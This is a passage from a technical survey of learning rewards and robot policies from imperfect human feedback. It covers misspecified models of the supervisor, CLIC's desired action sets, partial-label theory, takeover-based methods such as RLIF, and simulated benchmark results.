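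In simulations by Hong and colleagues, reward error grew at most linearly with model error. The simulated people underestimated how often the controls would slip, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained one policy to imitate all ten. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the pad was, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitated human policy into the assumed model. Some improvement was built into the test, because the mixture ended at the true policy. A sudden large error could still have appeared along the way, but none did.

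### Wrong about what she could have done

The noisily rational formula divides by a sum over the options the person had, so the learner needs a list of them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the list is wrong. In its example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that thinks she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Her purchase is no evidence for any of this, because she knew of only one pack.

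Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot a route across a grid containing patches of lava. Each simulated person picked the best route on her own list. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by being wrong about that list, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Best route is on | Robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | Leaves out some of her routes | 0.04 |
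| Both lists | Has all her routes and extra ones | −0.04 |
| Both lists | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| Robot's list only | Has all her routes and extra ones | 0.23 |
| Robot's list only | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The average in the last row comes from a few large failures, the worst with a regret of nearly 25. In such a case, the person has only two routes, both long and through lava, and she picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options includes that route but not the other, and every alternative on it is shorter and safer. Because she appears to have rejected all of those, the robot infers that she prefers long routes with plenty of lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

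They also proved that some of these errors cancel on average. Suppose she would choose the same route from either list, and that any pair of lists is equally likely to occur with hers and the robot's swapped. Swapping the lists flips the sign of the regret, so the expected regret is zero. This explains why the first two rows mirror each other.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards long lists, which make the harmless kinds of error more likely. However, the average gain in the second row was only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49. A longer list also wouldn't help with the shopper, because the robot already assumes she considered an option she never noticed. The same problem appears in their realistic test, where a person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the route. She considered only routes that finished there, and so missed one that avoided the lava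 altogether. The robot assumed she had considered that route and rejected it, and the regret was 0.67.

### Literal people and teachers

A person may also choose her signal for its effect on the learner. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared a literal person, who acts to satisfy her own preferences, with a teacher, who picks the behaviour that will be most informative. A driver who prefers the left side of the track might teach this by demonstrating on a stretch where both sides are the same length, so the learner cannot mistake her preference for an attempt to take the shorter route.

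A learner can interpret either person literally or as a teacher. Milli and Dragan proved that when both sides want the same outcome, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. a teacher, with a learner that expects teaching
2. a teacher, with a literal learner
3. a literal person, with a literal learner
4. a literal person, with a learner that expects teaching

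The proof compares each case with the next. The learner in the first case responds as well as possible to a teacher, so it does at least as well as the literal learner in the second. The teacher in the second case responds as well as possible to a literal learner, so she does at least as well as the literal person in the third. The learner in the third case responds as well as possible to a literal person, so it does at least as well as the learner in the fourth. A designer who doesn't know which kind of person the system will face is therefore safer using a literal learner. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data supported this conclusion.

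The theorem assumes that the teacher knows how a literal learner will interpret her actions. A driver who wants 10 degrees and knows that the car will copy her angle exactly would steer 10. The theorem therefore does not cover a driver who wants 10 degrees but steers 14, even though she is trying to teach.

### Which errors each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which kinds of real people each common model of the human can be used on successfully. They assume unlimited data, so the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. They count the inference as successful if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

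| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole order right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if her likeliest action in each state is the best one and she sometimes takes the others | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy (she trades reward against unpredictability) | No simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

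The middle row is somewhat reassuring for users of the noisily rational model. Suppose a driver passes a box by the best route 50 per cent of the time, by the worst 40 per cent and by a middling one 10 per cent. The learner still identifies the best route, but it ranks the worst above the middling one and will choose the worst if something blocks the best. The driver who exaggerates fails even the easier standard, because her most likely action is 14 degrees and the best is 10.

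A wrong β doesn't change the order of the inferred values because it only stretches or shrinks them. At the fork, the learner inferred a difference of 1.5 instead of 1 and would still turn left. Hong and colleagues measure error by squared distance, which is above zero here even though the turn is correct. The squared distance can also be tiny when the turn is wrong. If left is worth 0.01 more than right and the learner infers that it is worth 0.01 less, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the car turns the wrong way.

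For this reason Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards by how they order policies. A distance of 0 means the same order, 1 means the reverse, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The results are worse under this measure. With β = 1, a person who values lap A at 0.01 more than lap B picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who values it at 0.01 less picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. These two people want opposite things but behave almost identically, so a tiny error in the model can cause one to be mistaken for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward has this weakness. Excluding small rewards does not fix it, because a reward function can contain large terms that cancel along every route and leave only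 a tiny difference between policies.

How much she loses when the learner gets her preference backwards depends on why her choices are so even. She loses little if she is nearly indifferent, but a lot if she cares a lot and is struggling with bad controls. The learner cannot tell which is the case from her choices alone.

Their results on the discount factor are harder to dismiss. Suppose the car can drive straight to the finish or stop at the pits on the way. One reward function gives 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. Another also gives 1 for the direct route, but gives −180 for entering the pits and 200 for the drive from there to the finish. At a discount of 0.90, the detour is worth −180 + 0.90 × 200 = 0 under the second function, so both functions favour the direct route. At 0.91 it is worth 2, and beats the direct route. A learner that assumes 0.90 cannot distinguish the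 functions. If the driver really plans with 0.91 and takes the direct route, the learner may infer the second function, under which she would have taken the detour. Larger penalties and rewards produce the same reversal from a smaller error in the discount, so no error is small enough to be safe in every case.

The same holds for a wrong belief about how the world responds to actions. Suppose a robot's floor is slippery, so that a step to the right ends up straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. If the person was moving on a slippery floor, the learner cannot tell which of these reward functions she has. But on a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first function favours going right and the second opposes it.

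Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a wrong discount does only proportionate harm. They bound the model error by

KL ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ̃ is the assumed discount and γ* is hers. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify the reward, and their tests had one unknown number, such as the value of the goal. That leaves no room for a charge of 180 and a payment of 200. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and count the worst, and they acknowledge that restricting the candidates may remove the counterexamples. The proportionate bound is also very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discounts of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a KL divergence of up to 500.

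The purpose of the reward also matters. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the same theory, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a reward used only to imitate someone need not match her real intentions, as long as it helps the imitation. Both reward functions reproduce her behaviour on the slippery floor, and the wrong one does damage only when someone moves the robot elsewhere.

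### How badly the default model does

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated what usually happens when a learner assumes a person is rational but the person is biased, which worst-case results do not show. They used artificial people because a real person's reward function is not available to check the learner's answer against.

A rational planner computes the value of each state from the Bellman equation:

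V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of the expected value of r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)

Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Shrinking the discount factor γ makes a person short-sighted, raising the probabilities of good outcomes makes them optimistic, and replacing the reward r with a function that magnifies losses makes them loss-averse. Each simulated person acted in 20 small random environments, and the learner had to infer which of 64 reward functions that person had.

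When the learner treated biased people as noisily rational, it did so badly that it could have done better by ignoring their behaviour and keeping its initial beliefs. A separate grid environment, with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away, shows how this happens. A person who plans at most four steps ahead goes for the small reward because she has not seen the larger one. Because the learner models her as having weighed both, it infers that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

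The learner could often improve on this by knowing only the type of bias, even if it assumed the wrong strength. A learner that assumed a lower discount factor also did better than the default when the person actually planned only a few steps ahead.

More surprisingly, a biased person's reward could be easier to infer than a rational person's, but only if the learner had the correct model of the bias. In a simulated motorway merge, blind guessing among four possible rewards gave a log loss (minus the log of the probability given to the right answer) of 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their reward, so even with the correct model the loss was 1.383. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, and the loss with the correct model fell to 0.690.

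These simulations and the stability theorem are the main support for the view that better models of people give better labels. On this view, designers should replace the default model with one of the supervisor's actual biases, because even a rough version often helps and a more accurate one should help more. The evidence comes from tasks where the reward had one to three unknown numbers. With richer rewards, the counterexamples about discounts and slippery floors show that a nearly correct model guarantees much less. The approach also depends on someone finding the better model.

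### Goals and biases from behaviour alone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot work out both a person's biases and her goals from her behaviour, however much of it the learner observes. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which includes her biases and turns R into actions. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

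For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Suppose a driver steers round every box on the track. She may be a competent driver who wants to avoid boxes, she may want to hit them but always choose the worst action for doing so, or she may want nothing and steer that way regardless. All three explanations predict the same steering on every track, so further observation will not show which is correct.

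When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Because the driver's goals and biases determine her policy, any program that produces them needs only a few more lines to produce the policy, and a few more to produce the explanation in which she wants nothing. That explanation is therefore never much more complex than the simplest one. Reversing both her goals and her planner also adds very little length, so the explanation in which she wants to crash and always fails is about as simple as the one in which she wants to avoid crashing.

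They also needed a conjecture, which they argued for but did not prove, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. They pointed out that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for separating goals from biases. These points don't rule out that her real goals and biases are the shortest explanation of her behaviour, because even the shortest program that produces that behaviour may be long. If the true explanation is the shortest, the empty one would be slightly longer, because it would have to use her real goals to reproduce her behaviour and then discard them.

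The argument may also prove too much, since it applies equally to physics. Someone could describe the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists still rely on simplicity. But a physicist who only wants to predict the recorded events can use either description, whereas a robot acts on the reward it infers, so the wrong explanation of the driver could lead it to steer into boxes.

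The reversed explanation is harder to rule out. It is only "about as simple", and a small difference in length can matter. Under a prior that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, one that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. Simplicity might therefore strongly favour one of the two drivers, but not necessarily the right one. In practice, designers choose between them by assumption. The noisily rational model requires β to be zero or more, which excludes people who systematically choose what they don't want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and hold that people must share some assumptions of this kind to judge one another's motives at all.

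A better model of the supervisor therefore needs evidence beyond the behaviour it is meant to explain. One source is a task whose goal the experimenter already knows. Hong and colleagues knew where the landing pad was in Lunar Lander, so they could see that the players were misjudging gravity rather than aiming for the crash site. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to have a program learn a person's biases and rewards in separate steps but, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that the approach faces significant practical difficulties.

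## Theorems on labels that assume less

A designer who cannot find out how a supervisor errs can choose a looser label that stays correct for many kinds of supervisor. *Beyond Behavior Cloning* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025), later revised as *From Action Labels to Sets*, introduced a method that does this for robot actions, called CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections). CLIC turns each correction into a region of acceptable actions, the desired action set, and trains the policy to act within it.

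### From a correction to a region

A desired action set contains the human's action a_h and excludes the robot's action a_r. It may contain other actions that are not the best. The label is correct if the set contains at least one best action.

The simplest such set is a half-space. With D for the distance between two actions, it is

{a : D(a, a_h) ≤ D(a, a_r)}

When an action is a single number, this is everything on the human's side of the midpoint. If the supervisor has shown a complete action, the designer can assume more and use a ball around it:

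{a : D(a, a_h) ≤ (1 − ε) · D(a_h, a_r)}

The radius is proportional to the disagreement between human and robot, and ε sets the ratio. At ε = 0.5, the ball reaches halfway from the human's action to the robot's. As ε approaches 1, the ball shrinks to the human's action.

A nudge gives a direction h but no distance, so the engineer again picks a step size e and sets a_h = a_r + e·h. With many action dimensions a half-space is then very loose, because it admits actions that go a long way sideways. CLIC trims it by inventing directions h⁻ at an angle α to h and assuming that the supervisor's direction was better than each of them. For every invented direction it compares two points,

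a⁺ = a_r + e·h and a⁻ = a_r + ε·e·h + (1 − ε)·e·h⁻

and keeps the actions nearer to a⁺. The region that survives all the cuts is a polytope, meaning a shape with flat sides. Because a⁺ and a⁻ are equally far from the point a_r + ε·e·h, every cut passes through that point. The polytope is therefore roughly a cone with its tip there, opening around h by α/2 on each side.

The cone extends indefinitely in the direction of the correction, so old nudges no longer hold the car back. D-COACH turned a nudge left from 2 degrees, with a step of 1, into an exact target of 3 degrees, which pulled the car back after it had learned to steer 10. With ε = 0.3, CLIC's label for the same nudge is "anything above 2.3 degrees", which still includes 10.

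The designer sets a wider angle α when they trust the supervisor's direction less. For directions that are 45 degrees off, Li and colleagues use α = 100 degrees and ε = 0.1. If the best action is exactly e away from the robot's, it then lies 49.4 degrees off the axis, measured from the cone's tip, which is within the 50 degrees the cone allows on each side. With α = 30 degrees, their setting for accurate directions, the cone would exclude it.

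### Two noisy corrections

Suppose the best action in some state is 0.6. The robot plays 0 and a noisy supervisor shows 0.9. Later the robot plays 1.0 and she shows 0.7. Behaviour cloning with a bell-curve policy averages the two targets and gets 0.8. The balls depend on ε:

| ε | Ball from the first correction | Ball from the second | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 1.35 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
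| 0.8 | 0.72 to 1.08 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.72 to 0.76 |

With ε = 0.5, the overlap keeps both 0.6 and 0.8, so after two corrections the sets do not yet improve on the average. If the robot plays 0.8 and she shows 0.65 as the third correction, the new ball runs from 0.575 to 0.725, which rules out 0.8, while the average of the three targets has only moved to 0.75.

With ε = 0.8, both balls miss the best action. They still overlap, so nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

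A little algebra shows what size of error a ball can absorb. If the robot needs to move by g and the supervisor overshoots by a fraction k, showing a move of (1 + k)g, the ball contains the best action when

k ≤ (1 − ε)/ε

At ε = 0.5, the label stays correct even if she doubles every correction. At ε = 0.8, she can exaggerate by only a quarter, but she exaggerated the first correction above by half.

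Errors that do not shrink along with the gap are harder to handle. The driver in the bend example wants 10 degrees but always steers 14. When the car steers 2, the ball with ε = 0.5 runs from 8 to 20 and contains 10. Once the car has improved to 8, the ball runs from 11 to 17 and excludes 10. A hand tremor of constant size causes the same problem late in training. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the random noise on demonstrations is proportional to the distance between the robot's action and the best one, which suits the ball because both shrink as the robot improves.

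### Training a policy on a region

A network has trouble learning a boundary at which the label jumps from 0 to 1, and a hard boundary also leaves no room for a wrong set. CLIC therefore gives each action a degree of membership. For a ball of radius r it is

m(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − D(a, a_h))/T))

For a half-space, D(a, a⁻) − D(a, a⁺) replaces r − D(a, a_h). For a polytope, the program multiplies the memberships of its half-spaces. The temperature T determines how gradually membership falls across the edge. At T = 0.05, the value Li and colleagues use for balls, an action on the edge has membership 0.5, one 0.1 inside has 0.88, and one 0.1 outside has 0.12.

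The program then samples actions from the current policy and computes a target distribution over them:

target(a) ∝ m(a) · π(a|s)

The loss is the KL divergence from the policy to this target,

L = sum over sampled actions of target(a) · log(target(a) / π(a|s))

and training changes π while treating the target as fixed. In Bayesian terms, the current policy is the prior and the correction is new evidence.

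With ε = 0.5, the first correction above gives the actions 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 memberships of about 0.007, 0.95 and 1. If the policy plays them in 50, 30 and 20 per cent of cases, the target gives them probabilities of 0.7, 58 and 41 per cent. This moves nearly all the probability away from 0.2 but barely changes the relative probability of 0.6 and 0.8. Li and colleagues chose this policy-weighted target over one that treats all actions in the set alike, because a set may contain many bad actions and the uniform version would pull the policy towards them.

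As a side effect, the soft edge makes the program favour the human's exact action a little more each time it replays a correction, because membership is highest at the centre of the ball. A policy that could take any shape, trained to convergence on the two original corrections, would settle on 0.7. This is closer to 0.6 than the average was, but it is also exactly the action the supervisor showed the second time.

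This scheme reduces to behaviour cloning as ε approaches 1 and T approaches 0, because the target's probability concentrates on a_h and the loss becomes −log π(a_h|s). The appendix to the revised paper lists ε = 1.0 for the ball method under noisy feedback. By the paper's definition, this gives a ball of zero radius with only the soft edge around it. Noisy feedback requires a larger ball, so the appendix may be using the opposite convention for ε.

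Pairwise ranking is the other limit. With α = 180 degrees and ε = 0.5, the polytope becomes the plain half-space between a_r and a_h. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width, its mean lies in that half-space exactly when it gives a_h at least as much probability as a_r, so the loss can be

L = max(0, log π(a_r|s) − log π(a_h|s))

This equivalence depends on the bell curve and fails for more flexible policies.

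### Whether the regions close in on the best action

Li and colleagues prove a convergence result for a single state with hard-edged sets. Let S_k be the overlap of the first k sets. They need three conditions:

- A1: after training, the policy chooses only actions inside S_k.
- A2: when the robot's action is not the best, the supervisor corrects it with some probability above zero.
- A3: the sets always share at least one best action.

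The argument is by contradiction. Each new set can only shrink the overlap, and by A3 the overlap never loses the best action. Suppose some region B of bad actions stayed in the overlap forever. The policy would sometimes play an action from B, and the supervisor would sometimes correct it. The new set would then exclude that action, contradicting the assumption that all of B stayed.

The step "the policy would sometimes play an action from B" does not follow from A1, because a policy can choose only actions inside the overlap and still never visit most of it. If the overlap is 0.55 to 0.85 and the policy has settled on 0.6, the supervisor has no reason to correct it again, and the bad actions near 0.85 stay in the overlap permanently. The proof must also assume that the policy keeps some minimum probability on every remaining bad region. The policy-weighted target makes this condition harder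 to meet, since it multiplies by the current policy and so cannot restore probability to actions the policy has abandoned.

In that example the gap is harmless, because the robot is already doing the right thing. A more useful result needs no exploration. Suppose the supervisor corrects only differences larger than some threshold d, as the simulated teacher in Li and colleagues' experiments does with d = 0.2. Every ball excludes all actions within ε·d of the one she corrected. By A1 the robot's later actions stay inside the overlap, so any two corrected actions are more than ε·d apart. If actions run from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.5, she can make at most about 20 corrections in that state. After that, the robot takes only actions she doesn't correct. This result doesn't cover the rest of the set, but the robot's behaviour is what matters. With seven action dimensions, the same count allows over a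 billion corrections.

A robot with continuous states also almost never visits the same state twice. Li and colleagues rely on the network to generalize each correction to similar states, but the proof doesn't cover that generalization.

A further difficulty is that the sets from two corrections may not overlap when there are several best actions. For example, one correction may send the robot left round a box and another may send it right. The original version of the paper intersected the sets if they overlapped and otherwise took both. But sets also fail to overlap when the supervisor has made a mistake, and this rule would then keep the mistake as a second good option. The proof in the revised version is for a single best action.

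A3 is the most fragile condition. Suppose each of 20 sets contains the best action with independent probability 0.95. The probability that all 20 contain it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so a strict intersection would usually exclude it. The probability that no more than two sets miss it is about 0.92, and soft membership makes use of this. An action that sits 0.1 outside one ball has its weight multiplied by 0.12, which the other nineteen sets can outweigh. With a hard edge, the factor would be 0, and no later evidence could restore the action's weight.

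Soft edges help only because the misses in this calculation are independent. If a driver always steers 14, she misses in the same direction every time the car gets close, and her twentieth correction has the same error as her first.

### Learning from lists of candidates

Classification researchers studied the same kind of label well before CLIC, under the names partial labelling and superset learning. *A Regularization Approach for Instance-Based Superset Label Learning* (2019) cites a 2002 paper on learning with multiple labels. In this setting, a picture comes with a list of candidate labels, and the standard assumption is that the true label is on the list.

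*Disambiguation of weak supervision with exponential convergence rates* (2021) gives an example in which half the annotators of a picture say "feline" and half say "orange with black stripes". The sensible conclusion is that the picture shows a tiger, but the answers are equally consistent with a picture that is a cat 20 per cent of the time, a lion 30 per cent and an orange car with black stripes 50 per cent. The answers alone cannot rule this out, so the learner needs a further principle, here that one label should account for as many of the answers as possible. CLIC adds the same principle when it intersects its sets, and the example of the two ways round a box shows where it can go wrong.

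The theory also gives a condition for lists to be informative enough to learn from. It uses the ambiguity degree, which is roughly the highest probability that a particular wrong label appears on the list alongside the true one. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023) extends this measure to groups of examples labelled together and proves that a degree below 1 guarantees learnability. For a single picture, the reason is that a wrong label that appears on 90 per cent of lists has only a 12 per cent chance of appearing on all of 20 independent lists, while one that appears on every list can never be ruled out.

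A1 lacks this condition, which for corrections means that every bad action must eventually be left out of some set. In classification the lists don't depend on the learner, but in CLIC the sets depend on what the robot did, so a bad action that the robot never goes near may never be excluded. With continuous actions, almost every set that contains 0.6 also contains 0.601, so the ambiguity degree is practically 1. This is a failure under the theory of discrete labels, but an error of 0.001 is usually acceptable for a robot.

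Candidate lists also don't require the designer to model the errors in detail, only that the true label be on the list. Some other methods for noisy labels use a table of how often each true label is recorded as each possible label. *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (2020) observes that assuming this table is known would often be too strong when the space of possible annotations is large and complex.

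### Guarantees for learning from takeovers

A convergence result for a single state does not account for a cloned policy drifting into states for which it has no labels. If such a policy slips with probability 1 per cent at each step and never recovers, it spends about 15 steps off course in a run of 60 and about 51 in a run of 120. The loss grows roughly with the square of the length of the run as long as slips are rare. DAgger guarantees that the loss grows linearly when labels are collected in the states the learner itself visits, so a 1 per cent error rate leads to 0.6 steps off course in 60 and 1.2 in 120.

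Spencer and colleagues extend this reasoning to EIL, the method that labels robot steps as good enough or bad by their distance from a takeover. Training runs for N rounds, and after each round the program retrains on all the labels so far. Their theorem states that at least one of the N policies satisfies

expected loss on the states it visits ≤ ε_N + γ_N

Here ε_N is the average loss, over all the rounds, of the best single policy chosen in hindsight, and the regret γ_N is how much worse the actual sequence of policies did. The result follows because the best of the N policies is at least as good as their average, and their average loss is, by definition, at most ε_N + γ_N. For suitably curved losses, the regret shrinks roughly as 1/N. That rate depends on the loss being convex, which is true for the linear scores on Spencer and colleagues' car but not for a neural network.

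The theorem holds for any loss, so it still applies when parts of the paper's loss are dropped. With only the "good enough" and "bad" labels, the guarantee still holds, so a supervisor whose only control is an emergency stop provides enough feedback. With only her recovery actions, the method reduces to HG-DAgger, and the guarantee covers only how well the policy copies her recoveries. In the paper's example, the path forks at the start. Going left always leads to a place where the supervisor takes over, and going right never does. A policy that goes left and then copies her recovery perfectly has an imitation loss of 0, the same as one that goes right. The loss on the timing labels distinguishes them because it is 2 for going left and 0 for going right.

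ε_N depends on whether the labels are consistent with one another, not on whether they are true. If a supervisor takes over at erratic moments, no policy can fit her labels and ε_N stays high, but if she always takes over a second too late, ε_N can be near 0. The bound can therefore be used to detect slips, but not misreadings.

Luo and colleagues prove a bound on the true reward instead. In RLIF the learner tries to avoid takeovers, and the supervisor has both a way of driving and a standard by which she judges. Let V* be the value of the best policy, V_own the value of her own driving and V_std the value of driving by her standard. Let q be the share of steps at which the learned policy differs from her driving or from her standard, whichever is larger, and δ the shortfall she tolerates at each step. Then

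V* − V_learned ≤ min(V* − V_std, V* − V_own) + δq/(1 − γ)

For DAgger they give the bound

V* − V_learned ≤ V* − V_own + δq/(1 − γ)

where q counts only differences from her own driving. Say that γ = 0.99, that V* is 92, that her standard is worth 90 and her driving 65, and that δ = 0.3 and q = 0.5 in both cases. The last term is 15. RLIF's shortfall is then at most 17 and DAgger's at most 42.

Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. The bounds do not quite establish that, because both are upper limits, and a method with a lower limit can still do worse in a given case. They also prove the bound labelled DAgger for the learner that avoids takeovers, with the supervisor's standard set equal to her own driving, and not for DAgger's algorithm. Their one-state example, meant to show that the bounds are tight, has a sign error that makes the learned policy better than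 the standard by δ, whereas the worst permitted policy is worse by δ. With the sign corrected, the example reaches the RLIF bound.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes a different supervisor from the one in the rest of the paper. In the main model, she takes over when her own action would be better than the robot's by her standard. Suppose she knows 10 degrees is right but always steers 14 herself. When the robot also steers 14, she doesn't take over because she would do no better, so the robot never learns to steer 10. In the proof, she takes over whenever the robot falls more than δ short of what her standard recommends, even if she would do the same thing herself. The advantage over imitation depends on this second kind of supervisor.

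Luo and colleagues also assume that her own driving would never provoke a takeover beyond the random ones. Combined with the rule in the proof, this means her driving falls short of her standard by at most δ at each step, and so by at most δ/(1 − γ) over a run. In the example above this limit is 30, which allows the gap of 25. With δ = 0.05 the limit would be 5. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a supervisor who judges strictly but drives badly, even though she would benefit most from the method.

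Her skill still matters, because the number of samples required in their analysis grows with the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a given state and how often she does. If the best policy brakes early before a bend and she never does, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

### Which of these assumptions are weaker

Papers on these methods often describe their assumptions as weaker, milder or relaxed. Only some of the comparisons meet the strict definition of a weaker assumption:

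| First assumption | Second assumption | Does the first imply the second? | Does the second imply the first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's action is a best action | The desired action set contains a best action | Yes | No |
| The best action is in the ball, with ε of 0.5 or more | The best action is nearer to the human's action than to the robot's | Yes | No |
| The same, with ε below 0.5 | The same | No | No |
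| The best action is nearer to the human's action than to the robot's | The human's action has a higher value than the robot's | No | No |
| The human acts well during takeovers | The human takes over at the right moments | No | No |
| The human's actions are right on average | The desired action set contains a best action | No | No |

The first row is the clear success because every desired action set contains the human's action, and so is correct if that action is best.

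The third row follows from the size of the ball. With the robot at 0, the human at 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the ball starts at 0.18, so it contains a best action of 0.3 even though that action is nearer to the robot than to the human.

The half-space and pairwise labels rest on the same assumption if value falls steadily with distance from a single best action, but on a real track it may not. Suppose the driver wants 10 degrees, the car steers 2, and she steers 14. If there is a kerb at 12, her action may be worse than the car's, even though 10 is nearer to 14 than to 2. Suppose instead that steering 2 degrees would hit a box, and she steers 20, which clears it. Her action is better, but 10 is nearer to 2. Li and colleagues' ordering, with comparisons as the weakest kind of supervision, therefore holds for how much the learner can infer from each label, but not always for the assumptions behind the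 label.

RLIF relies on when the supervisor intervenes rather than on the actions she then takes, so it suits a clumsy driver who notices trouble early but not a skilled one who takes over at random. CLIC also relies to some extent on timing. If the robot is already taking the best action, 0.6, and the supervisor "corrects" it to 0.7, any set built from that correction excludes 0.6 by definition.

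This also explains the last row. A supervisor who gives noisy but unbiased labels at every step is rarely exactly right, so the strict reading of behaviour cloning fails for her. Squared-error training only needs her labels to be right on average, and with enough of them it finds 0.6. The sets do worse. Suppose the robot plays 0.5 and she is equally likely to show 0.3 or 0.9. Her average is 0.6, but with ε = 0.5 the first label gives a ball from 0.2 to 0.4 and the second a ball from 0.7 to 1.1, and both exclude 0.6.

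## Training experiments with simulated and single human supervisors

Desired action sets have done better than plain averaging in most training experiments so far, although in theory averaging should do better when a supervisor's labels are noisy but right on average. Researchers usually programmed the supervisor themselves, so each result depends on how closely that program matched a method's assumptions.

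### CLIC on four simulated tasks

Li and colleagues tested CLIC on four simulated robot tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), fitting a square nut over a peg (Square), putting a can in a bin (Pick-Can) and lifting an object with two arms (TwoArm-Lift). The supervisor was a script that could already do each task. Every second step, it compared its own action with the robot's and corrected the robot if the two differed by more than 0.2. Each method trained for 160 episodes, with three repeats. The success rates come from 80 test runs per repeat, late in training.

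The exact-target methods in the comparison included Diffusion Policy, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps to produce an action, and implicit behaviour cloning, which uses the same kind of energy-based model as CLIC. Proxy Value Propagation represented methods that use pairwise labels.

The script gave four kinds of correction. An accurate correction was its own action, and a Gaussian one was that action plus random noise. A misdirected correction had the right length but pointed 45 degrees away from the best action. A relative correction pointed exactly the right way but always had a length of 0.2. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, averaged over the four tasks:

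| Correction | Ball sets | Polytope sets | Diffusion Policy | Implicit cloning | Pairwise labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 97.4 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 57.8 | 11.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 94.0 | 90.6 | 34.0 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| Misdirected | 96.0 | 88.4 | 29.9 | 32.2 | 0.0 |
| Relative | 0.0 | 93.3 | 1.5 | 17.9 | 2.8 |

These averages are recalculated from the results for each task, because some averages in the paper don't match those results. For example, the paper gives 6.6 per cent for pairwise labels with accurate corrections and 93.3 per cent for ball sets with Gaussian noise. The differences don't change the order of the methods in any row.

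With accurate corrections, every method's assumption was true, because the script's action was the best one by definition. Ball sets did about as well as Diffusion Policy, so assuming less did not noticeably hurt performance here. The pairwise labels were also correct every time, but the policy trained on them succeeded in only 44 per cent of runs on Push-T and in none on the other three tasks. The labels gave too little information, which matters more when actions have more dimensions. Actions have two dimensions in Push-T and seven or fourteen in the other tasks.

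Training on comparisons alone can still work. Li and colleagues also trained a bell-curve policy only on comparisons, inventing 128 for each correction, and it averaged 83 per cent. HG-DAgger, which trained the same kind of policy to copy the corrections exactly, averaged 78 per cent.

### Why noise hurt some methods more

Gaussian noise made the exact-target assumption false for practically every label, and Diffusion Policy fell to zero on Square and TwoArm-Lift. The noise also fairly often broke the assumption behind the ball sets. In each action dimension, its standard deviation was about 0.71 times the distance between the robot's action and the best one. With that much noise, even the largest ball CLIC allows, which reaches from the supervisor's action to the robot's, contains the best action only about 76 per cent of the time. A strict intersection of 20 such sets would almost certainly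 exclude it. However, CLIC's sets have soft edges, which allow for occasional misses, and the network can pool corrections from similar states.

Li and colleagues attribute the other methods' decline to strictly assuming that labels are accurate. That doesn't fully explain why HG-DAgger fell from 78 to 17 per cent. Its bell-curve policy averages its labels, and the noise was zero on average, so the errors should largely cancel given enough labels for similar states. A likely reason for the drop is that 160 episodes may have supplied too few, because with seven action dimensions the noise was typically almost twice as large as the correction the robot needed.

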